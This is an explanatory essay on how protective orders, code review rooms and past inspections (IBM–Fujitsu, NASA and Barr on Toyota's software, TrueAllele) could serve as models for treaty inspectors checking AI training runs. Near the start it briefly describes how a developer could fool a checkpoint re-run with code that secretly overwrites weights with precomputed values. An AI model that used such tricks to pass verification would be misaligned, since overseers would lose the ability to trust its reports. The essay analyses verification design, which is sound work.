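# Source-code review rooms and antitrust clean teams as precedents for inspecting AI secrets

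## Training code, model weights and the problem of letting an inspector look

Under a treaty, a company that develops AI models has declared a training run, the long computation in which a model learns from data. An inspector comes to the company's offices to check that the run matched the declaration. The company's lawyer asks what the inspector wants to see, touch and take away.

No treaty of this kind exists yet. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses how the two countries might check each other's claims about AI. The methods it describes vary in maturity and need more research and testing. But the problem of letting an inspector look at secrets has a long history outside AI. US courts make companies show their source code to an opponent's experts in patent suits. Merging companies let a small walled-off team study both firms' prices and customers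 before the deal closes. Microsoft, Google and Huawei have opened code to outside inspectors. The rules in these cases look much alike: a computer with no internet connection in a locked room, a short list of approved people, limits on notes and copies, and a penalty for misuse.

If the treaty already grants the inspector access, whether rules like these could govern the visit depends on what the inspector needs to see and how each of those things could leak.

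### What checking a training run involves

Much of what a treaty might cover can be stated in short claims. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives examples: how much computation and data the training run used, how many parameters the model has (the numbers it learns), and which tests the developer ran on it, when, and with what results. Ideally, the inspector would get only a yes or a no. The paper proposes special chips that could confirm that a run met the requirements without revealing the exact figures.

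Without such chips, the checker has to look more closely to get a yes or no. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes one method, which is to repeat parts of the training run. Developers save checkpoints, which are snapshots of the partly trained model, during training. The checker picks pairs of neighboring checkpoints at random, runs the declared code on the declared data starting from the earlier one, and sees whether this produces the later one. If it does, that is good evidence that the declared training produced that stretch of the run.

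A re-run that reproduces a later checkpoint is good evidence only if the code really trains the model. A developer could submit a program that looks like training but overwrites the model's weights with values computed beforehand and hidden in the data. The re-run would then reproduce the checkpoint but would not show how the model was trained. Someone has to read the code or find another way to rule out this trick.

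Letting an inspector read the code could expose the developer's secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers re-running declared work in a data center that both sides trust, with the center reporting only whether the declaration was correct. The paper still counts the need for code access as a major downside. It suggests that in some of the futures where states would want such checks, the code would be as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons.

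### Code, data and weights

Training code prepares the data for an AI model and trains the model on it. Training data is the text, images and other material the model learns from. Model weights are the numbers the model learns in training, and anyone with a full copy can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report from the US research organization RAND, describes them as the parameters that "encode the core intelligence of an AI".

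Programmers write source code, which is text that other programmers can read, often with comments explaining why a line is there. Other software translates that text into instructions a machine can execute. Someone who has only the running program can watch what it does but will struggle to work out how, which is why many companies sell the program and guard the source. An inspector may be shown innocent source code when the program that actually ran was built from different code. Model weights are a file of numbers that a running program loads, and nobody can read that file the way an engineer reads source code.

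Secrets in code mostly leak as ideas. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. It draws on a workshop and follow-up talks with 20 experts in AI and security. Some insights, such as a complete training pipeline, can take tens of thousands of lines of code, which no visitor will memorize. But some of the most valuable ones are short enough to leak through an overheard phone call, a chat at a party or a glimpse of a screen.

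Those short ideas are very valuable. According to the RAND team, better algorithms halved the computation language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. A stolen training method can also remain useful through several generations of models. It would be useless to most people, because exploiting it takes chips, data and good engineers. But rival developers and the states behind them, who have the most interest in a treaty inspection, are also the most likely to have all three.

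Weights are nearly the opposite. A company can keep them on its servers and off everybody's laptop, and nobody can memorize them, so a thief has to copy the file. The thief can then immediately run the model, or train it further for another purpose, without doing any of the research. A room from which nobody can copy anything should therefore protect weights rather well but code secrets only partly. However, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that access to weights can also reveal some of the techniques behind them.

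Training data falls somewhere in the middle. A thief would have to copy the mass of raw files, but a visitor could remember the methods for choosing and cleaning them.

### What the law counts as a secret

Under the U.S. Code (2021), almost any business, scientific or technical information can be a trade secret, including programs and code. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have economic value because other people don't generally know it and can't readily find it out. Unpublished training code and weights seem to qualify easily, as long as the company guards them.

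Facts an employee memorizes on the job can also be trade secrets if they meet the legal definition, according to *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. A company can therefore still own an idea after the employee who remembers it leaves. But it may be hard to prove that a rival's later product came from that idea and not from the rival's own work.

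A company can show a secret to an outsider and keep its legal protection because the law requires "reasonable measures" to protect the secret rather than absolute secrecy. Companies routinely share secrets with employees and suppliers under contracts that forbid them to pass the information on. Showing information to an outsider who has an enforceable duty of silence doesn't make it generally known, and a court would expect the company to insist on that duty as one of its reasonable measures.

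A secret can lose protection if its owner later becomes careless. IPWatchdog's *Defending Trade Secrets with Protective Orders* (2020) describes a Texas case in which the two sides had agreed on confidentiality rules. One party then used its exhibits at trial, in open court, without getting the separate order or agreement those rules required. A concurring opinion concluded that the party had failed to take reasonable measures, and that the trial court was wrong to seal exhibits the public had already seen. A treaty body could make a similar mistake if it had careful rules for the inspector's visit but none for the meeting where delegates discuss the findings.

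Foreign inspectors could also face criminal prosecution. Under the economic espionage section of the U.S. Code, a person commits a crime by copying, sketching, photographing or downloading a trade secret without authorization, knowing that this will benefit a foreign government. A treaty would give inspectors some authorization, but how much of the law still applied to them inside the building would depend on how precisely the terms of access defined that authorization.

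### Discovery and the protective order

Many of the precedents come from lawsuits because US courts can force a company to disclose information. Discovery is the stage before trial in which each side must give the other relevant documents and information on request. In *Trends in Protective Orders Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(c)*, Guenego traces the broad American discovery rules to a hope that full disclosure would make lawsuits fair, quick and cheap, but complains that abuse of discovery has become commonplace.

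Secrecy alone doesn't excuse a company from discovery. In *Bridgestone Americas Holding, Inc. v. Mayberry* (2007), the Indiana Supreme Court laid out a test that federal courts had by then applied for over 25 years. The company must first show that the information is a trade secret or similar confidential material and that disclosure would do harm. If it succeeds, the other side must show that the information is relevant and necessary to its case. The judge then weighs that need against the harm. The court wanted judges to be careful because a litigant might otherwise use a lawsuit to steal a secret, or to pressure a company into settling for fear of losing one. Developers will have the same fear about a treaty inspection requested by a rival state.

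When disclosure goes ahead, it is usually under a protective order, a court order that limits who may see secret evidence, how, and for what purpose. Lawyers call the company whose secrets are at stake the producing party. The reviewer is the person who examines those secrets, usually a lawyer or a hired expert. Rule 26(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows a judge to make such an order "for good cause" and mentions trade secrets and confidential research.

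Appeals courts have required the party seeking secrecy to show specific harm for each document it wants to protect, according to *Confidential Discovery*, a guide from the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency. The guide also quotes a 1988 ruling that the public has no right to demand discovery material that only the private parties hold, so a reviewer can see a great deal that a journalist cannot.

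Producing parties can make the rules too strict. The American Association for Justice, an organization of plaintiffs' lawyers, warns about manufacturers that refuse to answer until a protective order is in place and then use overly strict terms to avoid full disclosure. The association has an interest in saying so, but the danger is real for inspections too, because a company could admit an inspector on terms so restrictive that the visit could never uncover a violation.

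### Evaluators without a judge

AI companies have recently begun to admit outsiders without court involvement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, and cited the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) made such evaluators one of five principles for legislation. Six companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, though Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

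Anthropic has gone furthest in practice. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the company brought in six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and gave them desks and company equipment. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic reasoned that it can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It said evaluators can look at this material on the public's behalf.

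Deciding what inspectors can tell the public has turned out to be the hard part. According to Ough's *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (2026), Amodei promised in September that evaluators could publish key findings without editorial control. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR stated its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings relied on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

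A committee of the UK House of Commons then asked for the full text. On December 4 Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused on the grounds that the missing material was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that a good case for not publishing something doesn't rule out showing it to the committee in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

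Byrne had drawn on the idea behind the protective order, that a company can disclose a secret to particular people without publishing it. The letter didn't specify who on the committee would read the report, where they would read it, or what would happen if somebody leaked it.

### Five questions

A promise of confidentiality means little until someone specifies those details. The same five questions arise in patent suits, mergers and treaty inspections.

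1. Who may look? A producing party will object less to a retired professor than to an engineer who goes back to work for a competitor next month. Under a treaty, the inspector's nationality and next job would matter in the same way.

2. Where may they look, and with what tools? A locked room and a computer with no connections make copying hard. They can also make checking hard. An inspector who can only scroll through tens of thousands of lines, with no way to search them or run them, could easily miss a line that overwrites the weights.

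3. What may leave? This covers notes, printouts and the final report, and whatever leaves needs protection at the other end. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they reached nothing sensitive, but it counted both incidents as near-misses.

4. What may the knowledge be used for? The usual answer is a use restriction, a rule that what the reviewer learns may serve only the stated purpose. Such a rule is simple to apply to a document. It is much harder to apply to an engineer who now knows which training method works and can't forget it.

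5. Who punishes a breach? In a US lawsuit the judge who made the protective order can also enforce it, against people who usually live and work within the court's reach. An international inspector may fly home to a government that would be glad to have the secret.

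## The source-code review room in US patent cases

Lawyers in a patent suit have to settle all five questions before anyone opens a file. Many start from the *Stipulated Protective Order for Litigation Involving Patents*, a 20-page model from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which covers San Francisco and Silicon Valley. The two sides fill in the blanks, choose among the optional clauses and ask the judge to sign. If they can't agree, the court's standard terms apply under its *Patent Local Rules*.

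Lawyers outside California use the form too. In IPWatchdog's *Outdated Protective Orders are Impeding Software Code Analysis* (2026), Bob Zeidman, an expert witness in software cases, calls it a de facto national standard and considers it antiquated.

### Where the practice came from

The practice has its legal origin in the U.S. Supreme Court's *E. I. du Pont de Nemours Powder Company v. Masland* (1917). Walter Masland had left Du Pont and planned to make artificial leather, and Du Pont sued to protect its secret processes. Masland answered that many of them were well known in the trade, and wanted to describe them to expert witnesses as part of the defense. The Court left in place for the time being a ban on telling the experts, though Masland could still talk to lawyers. If experts became necessary, the trial judge would decide "whether, to whom, and under what precautions" to reveal the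 secrets.

A secured room for reading source code existed by the late 1980s, but it came out of a private arbitration. IBM had accused the Japanese computer maker Fujitsu in 1982 of copying its operating-system software. Fujitsu paid $833 million under the settlement, according to Time's *Intellectual Property*. The arbitrators also let Fujitsu look at IBM's newer code. According to the trade news site Tech Monitor, Fujitsu staff who didn't otherwise develop software could read it in a secured facility in Japan under an independent administrator. The survey sheets they filled out could contain only interface information, which describes what a program does but not how. Each sheet had to pass a check before it left the building, and Fujitsu's developers could then use whatever was on it.

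Fujitsu paid between about $26 million and $51 million for the first year of this access. Tech Monitor reported that programs went into the facility only after IBM had put them on general release. Bühring-Uhle (1991), in *The IBM – Fujitsu Arbitration*, stressed how unusual it was for the companies to ask the arbitrators to design a regime for the following ten years as well as settle past disputes. In some ways this arrangement resembles a treaty inspection more than a patent suit does, because the companies came from different countries and a neutral person ran the room. But the arbitrators wanted Fujitsu to use what it learned, and the parties to a treaty would want the opposite.

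It is unclear whether American judges borrowed from the IBM facility. The federal court in Delaware adopted default rules for source code on December 8, 2011, according to *Default Discovery Standards* by Horwitz, Moore and colleagues. In *Computer Software-Related Litigation* (2013), Loren, a law professor, and Johnson Laird, a computer scientist, criticized what they called the overly protective order. Schulman drew on about twenty years of examining code for lawsuits in *Source Code Protective Orders* (2019) and found that the terms were still getting stricter.

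### Which code gets the label, and who may read it

The California model has an optional top level of secrecy for source code. It covers the code itself, programmers' comments, revision histories, and formulas and engineering specifications that describe algorithms in detail. Material qualifies only if disclosing it would carry a substantial risk of serious harm that milder measures can't avoid. A written recipe for training an AI model would fit this definition easily. Model weights fit less well, since they are neither code nor a description of an algorithm.

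The model order prohibits mass or routine labeling, and a judge can penalize a company for it. The other side can challenge a label at any time, and the company then has to persuade the judge that the material deserves it.

In practice, companies label all their source code confidential. Schulman found that the usual duty to show specific harm seems to disappear when source code is involved, even though much of the code in a commercial product may be open source, which anyone can download. A colleague told Schulman about a patent suit against Google in which the court cleared the courtroom whenever the code came up, although the code was part of Linux, a public operating system, with some changes by Google. Companies have a practical excuse for labeling everything, because finding the real secrets in a large body of code takes engineers a lot of time.

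Very few people may read code that carries the label, mainly the other side's outside lawyers and the experts they hire. The other side's employees, including its in-house lawyers, may not. In-house lawyers with no part in competitive decision-making (the firm's choices on products, prices or research) can sometimes see other highly confidential papers, but not source code under the model order.

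The vetting procedure for experts excludes anyone who has worked for either side or for a competitor of either side, or who expects to. The side that wants to use an expert sends the producing party the person's name, home city, résumé and current employer. It also lists everyone who has paid the expert for work in the field over the past five years, and every case in which the expert has testified in that time. The producing party has 14 days to object in writing, with detailed reasons. The two sides then have seven days to discuss any objection.

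If the two sides still disagree, the side that wants the expert has to go to the judge, but the side that objects has to prove that the risk of harm outweighs the need for that expert. So a company can delay an expert by a few weeks but can't veto one. A treaty that let developers reject inspectors without giving reasons would give them more power than a patent defendant has.

US courts have applied this approach even to a Chinese state-owned company. Nixon Peabody's *Managing source code discovery in patent and high tech intellectual property litigation* (2025) describes a dispute between the chipmaker Micron and YMTC, which the US government had put on a restricted export list. Micron argued that the trial court hadn't properly weighed national security. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, found the protective order sufficient. The order let only outside lawyers, experts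 and court staff see the source code, not either company's employees or officers.

### The two-year bar on patent work

Someone who has read a competitor's code can't unlearn what it contains, and the California model addresses one consequence of this in an optional clause called the prosecution bar. "Prosecution" here means obtaining patents. The owner of a pending application can still amend its claims, the sentences that define what the patent will cover. A lawyer who had seen a competitor's code could use that knowledge to reword the claims so that they described the competitor's product, and the competitor would then face the resulting patent.

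The bar prohibits anyone who sees the protected code from taking part in patent prosecution in the same subject area. It covers drafting, amending or advising on claims, directly or indirectly, before any patent office in the world. It starts when the person first gets access and ends two years after the case is over. The person may still help challenge other people's patents.

The clause bans a kind of work, which is much easier to enforce than a ban on using what a reviewer remembers, because the patent office knows who filed an amendment. The equivalent for an AI inspector would be a period without any work on training models.

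Judges may not accept a much broader ban. Schulman's *Source Code & Software Patents* describes a 2011 case in which a court refused a company's request to bar the other side's expert from similar work for four years. Such bans would reduce the number of people able to do this work, and probably even fewer people understand frontier AI training.

### The computer, the paper and the aftermath

The producing party loads its code onto a secured computer in a secured room, normally at its own lawyers' office. Under the model protective order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the computer has no internet access or network link to other computers. The room is open during business hours or at other times the sides agree on. The reviewer must be able to read and search the code reasonably, but may not copy any of it onto a recording device.

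The company may watch, but only to make sure that nobody records, copies or transmits the code. This limit protects the reviewer, because anyone who can see the screen can see what the reviewer is searching for and guess what the reviewer suspects. A treaty inspector would need the same protection, because a developer that knew which file had drawn attention could prepare an explanation or tamper with the evidence.

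The reviewer can ask for printouts of limited portions of the code that are reasonably necessary for things like court filings, expert reports or depositions (sworn interviews before trial). The reviewer can't ask for printouts in order to read the code for the first time, because a team could then print everything and never come back to the room. The company makes the printouts and puts a number and a secrecy label on the pages. If the company thinks a request is too large, the reviewing side has to justify the request.

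The reviewing side must keep a record of everyone who has inspected any part of the code, on screen or on paper. It must keep the printouts locked up and may not scan or photograph them. It can make extra copies only if they are necessary for the case. When lawyers use a printout in a deposition, the company collects it at the end of the day.

If protected material reaches the wrong person, the side responsible must immediately tell the company in writing and do its best to get every copy back. It must also explain the order to whoever received the material and ask that person to sign an agreement to follow it. These steps work well enough for a lost document but do little when someone reveals a training trick in conversation, because there is no copy to get back.

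The reviewing side has 60 days after the case finally ends to return or destroy the material and certify that it has done so. Under a large exception, however, lawyers may keep an archive of filings, exhibits, expert reports and consultants' work, even where these contain the secrets. The lawyers must still keep the secrets confidential, but the archive could be stolen or hacked, so AI developers would have good reason to ask for a narrower exception.

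Each expert also signs a one-page undertaking, acknowledging that a breach can be punished as contempt of court. The expert accepts the California court's authority even after the case ends, and names someone in California to receive legal papers on the expert's behalf.

### Delaware's escrow agent

The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware's two-page *Default Standard for Access to Source Code* applies when the parties haven't agreed on something else. It places the computer holding the source code with an escrow agent, a neutral third party, rather than with the producing party, and the two sides share the cost.

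| | Northern California model | Delaware default |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Office of the company's lawyers, or another agreed place | Independent escrow agent |
| Reviewers | Outside lawyers and vetted experts, with no fixed number | Two outside lawyers and two experts |
| The company during the review | May watch for copying | No access to the computer for the rest of discovery |
| Tools | Reasonable search, with no list of programs | Programs to view, search and compare files and to compute checksums |
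| Printing | Portions reasonably necessary for the case | Only if the company agrees or the court orders it |
| Check on the files | None | A list of every file with its checksum |

The file list helps detect possible tampering with the evidence by the company, a danger the California model mostly doesn't address. A checksum is a short value that a program computes from a file, and changing even one character in the file will almost certainly change the value. The reviewer can recompute the checksum at any time and compare it with the list. Delaware's standard calls for MD5 checksums. Cryptographers showed in 2004 how to make two different files with the same MD5 value, so an inspector facing a well-funded developer would want a newer type.

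Checksums can't reveal a file that the company left off the list. If the court decides that missing files are a real issue, the company must also provide instructions and its build tools, the programs that turn source code into a working application. The reviewers can then try to rebuild the application. If an essential file is missing, the build will usually fail.

Even if the code in the review room builds successfully, the company may still have sold or run a different program. To rule that out, someone would have to prove binary equivalence, meaning that the program in use came from that code.

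California's model mainly protects the company from the reviewer. Delaware's does too, with stricter limits on printing, but it also protects the reviewer from the company. A treaty inspector needs that second protection more than most patent experts do, because the inspector is there to check whether the developer is cheating.

### Fights over pages, notes and tools

Apple has repeatedly asked judges for tighter printing rules. In a June 2014 case, which K&L Gates' *Farstone Tech., Inc. v. Apple, Inc* summarizes, it proposed treating any printing beyond 30 pages as presumptively excessive and capping the total at 250 pages or 10 percent of the code, whichever was greater. The judge rejected both limits as arbitrary and kept the "reasonably necessary" test.

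Apple tried again that October in the Northern District of California, proposing a cap of 250 pages, with no more than 25 consecutive pages. It warned of "potentially devastating and irreparable competitive harm". In *OpenTV, Inc. et al v. Apple, Inc*, Magistrate Judge Westmore (2014) pointed out that Apple hadn't yet produced any code and saw no need for a limit at that stage. Westmore also rejected both Apple's proposal of three extra copies and OpenTV's proposal of seven.

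Other judges do set numerical limits. *Judge Albright Rules on Disputed Source Code Protocol* (Williams, 2020) reports that in a 2020 suit against Facebook, a Texas judge set an initial limit of 250 printed pages, with no more than 25 consecutive, and left room for more if the plaintiff needed them. At about 50 lines a page, 250 pages hold about 12,500 lines, which could be a large part of an AI training pipeline. A valuable short idea would fit on one page, so page limits help against bulk copying but do little to protect such an idea.

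Notes pose a similar risk, since a reviewer with enough time could copy the code by hand. The Texas judge allowed notes on a computer, up to a baseline of 200 pages, and the parties had agreed that the notes would contain no code. In 2013 Apple won stricter terms in *EPL Holdings, LLC v. Apple, Inc.*, a case covered by K&L Gates. The reviewers had to take notes on an encrypted computer that Apple supplied. They couldn't bring in phones or other recording devices, though Apple promised them a landline. The court also left the burden of justifying paper copies on the reviewing side.

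The location of a review room can matter as much as its rules. Facebook had to carry its code to a single location, with the plaintiff paying the travel costs. When a company stores its code abroad, courts weigh security against convenience and efficiency, but they often expect the parties to choose the location themselves (Finnegan, 2024).

Zeidman complains in IPWatchdog about limits on the tools used to review code. To find out whether one company copied another's code, Zeidman uses a program that looks for matching fragments and then searches the internet for them, because a match that also appears in public code may be innocent. An offline computer can't run that search. Zeidman also describes lawyers who objected only to the comparison tool, even though they had accepted many other tools that could go online and the computer had no internet connection.

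Zeidman wants judges to allow connected computers with firewalls and antivirus software, and argues that companies already keep their code in online repositories. This is a reasonable point about ordinary software, but Zeidman's own tools need the connection. Schulman, who criticizes many of the rules, accepts that even a web search for a snippet of code can leak confidential information. That risk seems to outweigh Zeidman's argument for AI training code, where a few lines may hold the secret.

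Reviewers may soon need the internet less. Peter Fry, another code reviewer, commented under Zeidman's article that capable AI coding models have been able to run on local machines since 2026. Schulman replied with a first attempt at a claim chart (a table that matches a patent's claims to code) that a small AI model had produced on a single graphics card. The producing party would still have to agree to allow such a model on its computer. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ Public AI Bans During Discovery Zero in on Privacy Risk* (2026) reports that judges have begun to write limits on AI tools into protective orders without banning the tools.

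Some restrictions have little to do with secrecy. Schulman suspects that companies sometimes want to make the review slow and expensive, and that law firms enforce odd rules, such as a ban on coffee, to impress their clients. Some firms relax the rules when the client isn't there. A company can also use its own restrictions in court later, by arguing that the other side's expert saw only part of the code. An AI developer could use the same argument against an inspector's finding.

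### One day in the room

Suppose a patent covers a method for choosing which photos a phone loads first, and a reviewer has flown in to check whether a phone maker's code uses it. Under the stricter kind of order Schulman describes, the day would go roughly like this.

The reviewer signs in at the phone maker's law firm at nine and leaves their laptop and phone in a separate break-out room. They take in paper, a pen and a copy of the protective order, in case there is a dispute about what it permits. A proctor who works for the phone maker's side sits in the room or just outside the door.

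The computer has no usable USB port, so the reviewer can't bring any software. The lawyers agreed on the tools weeks ago, perhaps without consulting a code reviewer. The reviewer searches thousands of files for words like "photo" and "priority". If the computer accepts typed commands, the reviewer can write small search programs, but some companies disable that feature. Some of the programmers' comments are in Korean, and the reviewer can't use an online translator.

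By eleven the reviewer has found a function with a very long name that might come from a public standard. To check, the reviewer writes the name on paper, walks down the hall to the break-out room and types it into a search engine, then writes down anything useful and walks back. The reviewer may also have to sign out and back in to use the toilet.

In the afternoon the reviewer traces how the function works and which other parts of the program use it, taking notes by hand. The notes give file names and line numbers and describe the steps in the reviewer's own words, because the order forbids copying out the code. The reviewer has to keep all the notes because the company may later get to inspect them.

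Before the room closes at six, the reviewer has to decide whether to ask for printouts. The company's lawyers look through the pages before handing them over, and so learn which files matter to the other side. Reviewers therefore have a reason to put off printing as long as they can.

The pages eventually go to the law firm that hired the reviewer, which keeps them locked up. The expert who will testify may be someone else, in another city, and may have to travel to the firm to read them. For each part of the patent claim, the expert's report cites the printed lines that match it. Some orders let the expert quote those lines, others allow only the names of functions, and a few allow neither.

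The report now falls under the same secrecy rules as the code. The client paying for it may get a copy with the key passages blacked out. To put the excerpt before the judge, the lawyers must either get the company's written permission or ask to file it under seal. Under the California model, if the judge refuses to seal it, the lawyers may file it in the public record unless the court instructs otherwise.

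## What experts found in code rooms: Toyota's engine software and a DNA-matching program

Reviewers in patent suits usually know what they are looking for, because the patent describes it. A treaty inspector would often have to find something nobody has described, such as a few lines of code that overwrite a model's weights. Engineers faced that harder task in two American disputes, one over cars that drivers said had sped up on their own and one over a DNA-matching program.

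### NASA's ten months with Toyota's code

In many Toyotas of the 2000s, the accelerator pedal sent a signal to a computer, which opened the throttle, the valve that lets air into the engine. In 2010, after complaints about sudden acceleration, the US traffic safety agency asked NASA engineers whether the electronics could be responsible. NASA studied the question for about ten months, and the government published the report in February 2011.

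The NASA engineers analyzed more than 280,000 lines of code and focused on the four-cylinder 2005 Camry. They used static analysis tools, which search code for known kinds of mistakes without running it. They also built models of parts of the program to see whether it could get into a dangerous state.

NASA's report described two failures that could in theory open the throttle without leaving an error code. One was two simultaneous faults in the pedal's sensors. The other was a software malfunction in the main processor that the backup chip did not detect. With the tools they used, the engineers found no software defect that would cause unintended acceleration by itself.

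The transportation secretary, Ray LaHood, announced that there was no electronic cause for dangerous high-speed acceleration in Toyotas. But NASA had warned in its report that a lack of proof didn't clear the system, because no reasonable amount of testing could show that software this complex was free of errors. Similarly, if a treaty inspector reports finding no violation, governments could easily announce that there was none.

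### Eighteen months in a room in Maryland

Jean Bookout was driving a 2005 Camry in Oklahoma in 2007 when, by Bookout's account, it accelerated and wouldn't stop. The crash injured Bookout and killed a passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Schwarz's family and Bookout sued Toyota and a parts maker, Aisan. The District Court of Oklahoma County's *Transcript of Afternoon Trial Proceedings* (2013) is from October 11, in the middle of the trial.

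The plaintiffs' software expert was Michael Barr, an engineer who specializes in the small computers built into machines. According to slides by his firm, Barr Group (2013), the reviewers signed confidentiality agreements and had access to the code for about 18 months in a secure room in Maryland. The team included three other engineers from the firm and looked at software for several models from roughly 2002 to 2010, including the Camry, the Tacoma and a Lexus sedan. They could build on NASA's earlier review.

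Barr testified that the team had found a way that NASA's hypothetical malfunction could happen. The program divided its work into tasks that took turns on the processor. One task calculated how far to open the throttle and also ran many of the checks meant to catch faults. If that task stopped, the throttle could stay open with those checks disabled. A single corrupted bit in memory could stop it. Engineers on the plaintiffs' side then shut the task down in real Camrys and confirmed that the driver could lose control of the throttle.

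Some of Barr's findings contradicted information Toyota had given NASA. NASA had understood that the 2005 Camry's main memory could detect and correct corrupted bits, but Barr said it couldn't. Toyota had also said the software used at most 41 percent of the stack, a part of memory where a program keeps track of unfinished work. Barr calculated 94 percent, which left much less room before the stack could overflow and damage other data.

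On October 24, 2013, the jury awarded $3 million in compensation and found that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard. The two sides settled confidentially before the jury decided on punitive damages. Toyota had argued that the driver was at fault and that nobody had shown the software failing in Bookout's car. After the verdict, it said it strongly disagreed. Barr had shown how the failure could happen but couldn't prove that it had happened on that road, because the failure would have left no trace in the car's computer. The jury had to decide what was more likely, so its verdict doesn't settle whether the software failed in Bookout's car.

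Barr's team had eighteen months to NASA's ten, which probably helped it find the defect NASA missed. It also started with NASA's findings, covered more models and worked for people who needed it to find a defect. The memory problem seems to me the clearest warning for an inspector. NASA had relied on the company's description of the hardware, and more hours of reading wouldn't necessarily have exposed the mistake, because somebody had to check the actual chip.

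### The rules Toyota accepted in federal court

The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Case Protective Order* (2011) gives an idea of how a long review of this kind can work. It comes from a large group of federal suits against Toyota over unintended acceleration. Bookout sued in state court, so the order doesn't establish what rules applied to Barr's team in Maryland. Toyota and the plaintiffs agreed to the terms after three hearings in early 2011. The published version blacks out long passages, including most of the physical security measures.

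The order put a neutral system administrator in charge of the computers and required the guards to come from a different company. The administrator maintained the machines, logged every change and loaded the reviewers' software. Until discovery ended, the room was open for two shifts on weekdays and one on Sundays, far more than the business hours in the Northern California model.

Reviewers could ask for any search or analysis tool with five business days' notice. If the tool wasn't commercially available, they had to give Toyota a copy. If Toyota objected, the tool stayed off the computer until the two sides or the judge resolved the dispute. The order's definition of source code also included the finished program files that run on a chip and the files that control how a program is built. If Toyota produced both kinds of file, a reviewer could test for binary equivalence, meaning whether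 the source code builds into the same program that runs on the chip.

The reviewers took notes in bound notebooks with numbered pages, so that a missing page would be obvious. Toyota had no right to see their work product, but it had up to ten business days to examine the final expert report before it left the building. An AI inspector could accept a similar delay if the developer could only ask for secrets to be removed, but if the developer could also dispute the conclusions, it would have two weeks to prepare its defense.

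Nobody could use material carried out of the room, or knowledge gained from the code, in any other dispute, patent application or lawsuit. If Toyota believed someone was breaking the rules on copying, it could ask the judge to cut off access and order compensation for the economic harm.

### A DNA program and a million-dollar fine

Cybergenetics, a private company in Pittsburgh, offered a much stricter room for reviewing the source code of its DNA-matching program, TrueAllele. In April 2017 two men fired into a crowd in Jersey City, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Police arrested Corey Pickett nearby and found a revolver and a ski mask along the escape route. The state laboratory couldn't interpret the DNA on the revolver, so prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics.

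TrueAllele analyzes samples that mix several people's DNA or contain very little of it. It calculates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data if the suspect's DNA is in the mixture divided by their probability if an unrelated person's is there instead. A ratio of a million means the data are a million times more probable if the suspect's DNA is present. The result depends on assumptions built into the program, such as how often a fragment of DNA fails to show up in a small sample.

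The company's co-founder, Mark Perlin, testified for two days about the program's reliability. Before cross-examination, Pickett's lawyers asked for the source code, along with test records, bug reports and design documents. Perlin's company offered a supervised inspection. The resulting ruling, *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, 2021), sets out the terms each side proposed.

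| | Cybergenetics' first offer | Pickett's proposal | Federal Toyota order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Company representative and constant video | None specified | Neutral administrator |
| Tools | No compiling or running the code | Any necessary software | Tools loaded on five business days' notice |
| Notes | By hand, then handed to the company | Notes, code snippets and screenshots | Numbered notebooks |
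| Penalty | $1,000,000, automatically | Civil and criminal sanctions for willful breach | Loss of access and compensation for actual harm |

Both proposals in the Pickett case called for a standalone computer and excluded anyone with a commercial stake in competing software. The company later gave up its demand for the expert's notes. Prosecutors agreed to use a court order instead of a private contract and to hold the inspection at their own office. But they kept the automatic fine, which applied even to negligent handling, and wanted the defense to carry $3 million in liability insurance.

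The defense's expert, Nathaniel Adams, was a systems engineer who had already reviewed the code of two similar programs. Adams objected that a rigorous inspection required compiling the code into a working program and running it. The ban on email was also a problem, because Adams would need to consult specialists in biology and statistics. Adams also doubted that any expert would accept automatic liability for every breach, so that clause could have prevented a review without anyone formally refusing access.

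### Eight and a half years of reading

TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines of code, written in MATLAB, a language for mathematical work. Perlin said that a few dozen lines of the dense code could take hours to decipher. He estimated that one person reading ten lines an hour would need about eight and a half years to read all of it.

Perlin's arithmetic is right if the reader works 2,000 hours a year, but Perlin was arguing against handing over the code and had a reason to make the job sound hopeless. At Perlin's pace, one person would have needed 14 years to read the 280,000 lines that NASA's team analyzed in ten months. Even at ten times that pace, one reader would need about ten months for the DNA-matching program, and few defendants could pay for that.

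NASA managed it because it had a team and software that could search for suspicious patterns. Barr's side could also test a suspicion in a real car. An expert with only a pen and a screen can still follow one calculation through the program, but has to guess which one to follow. Experts' findings therefore depend more on time, tools and permission to run the code than on the right to enter the room.

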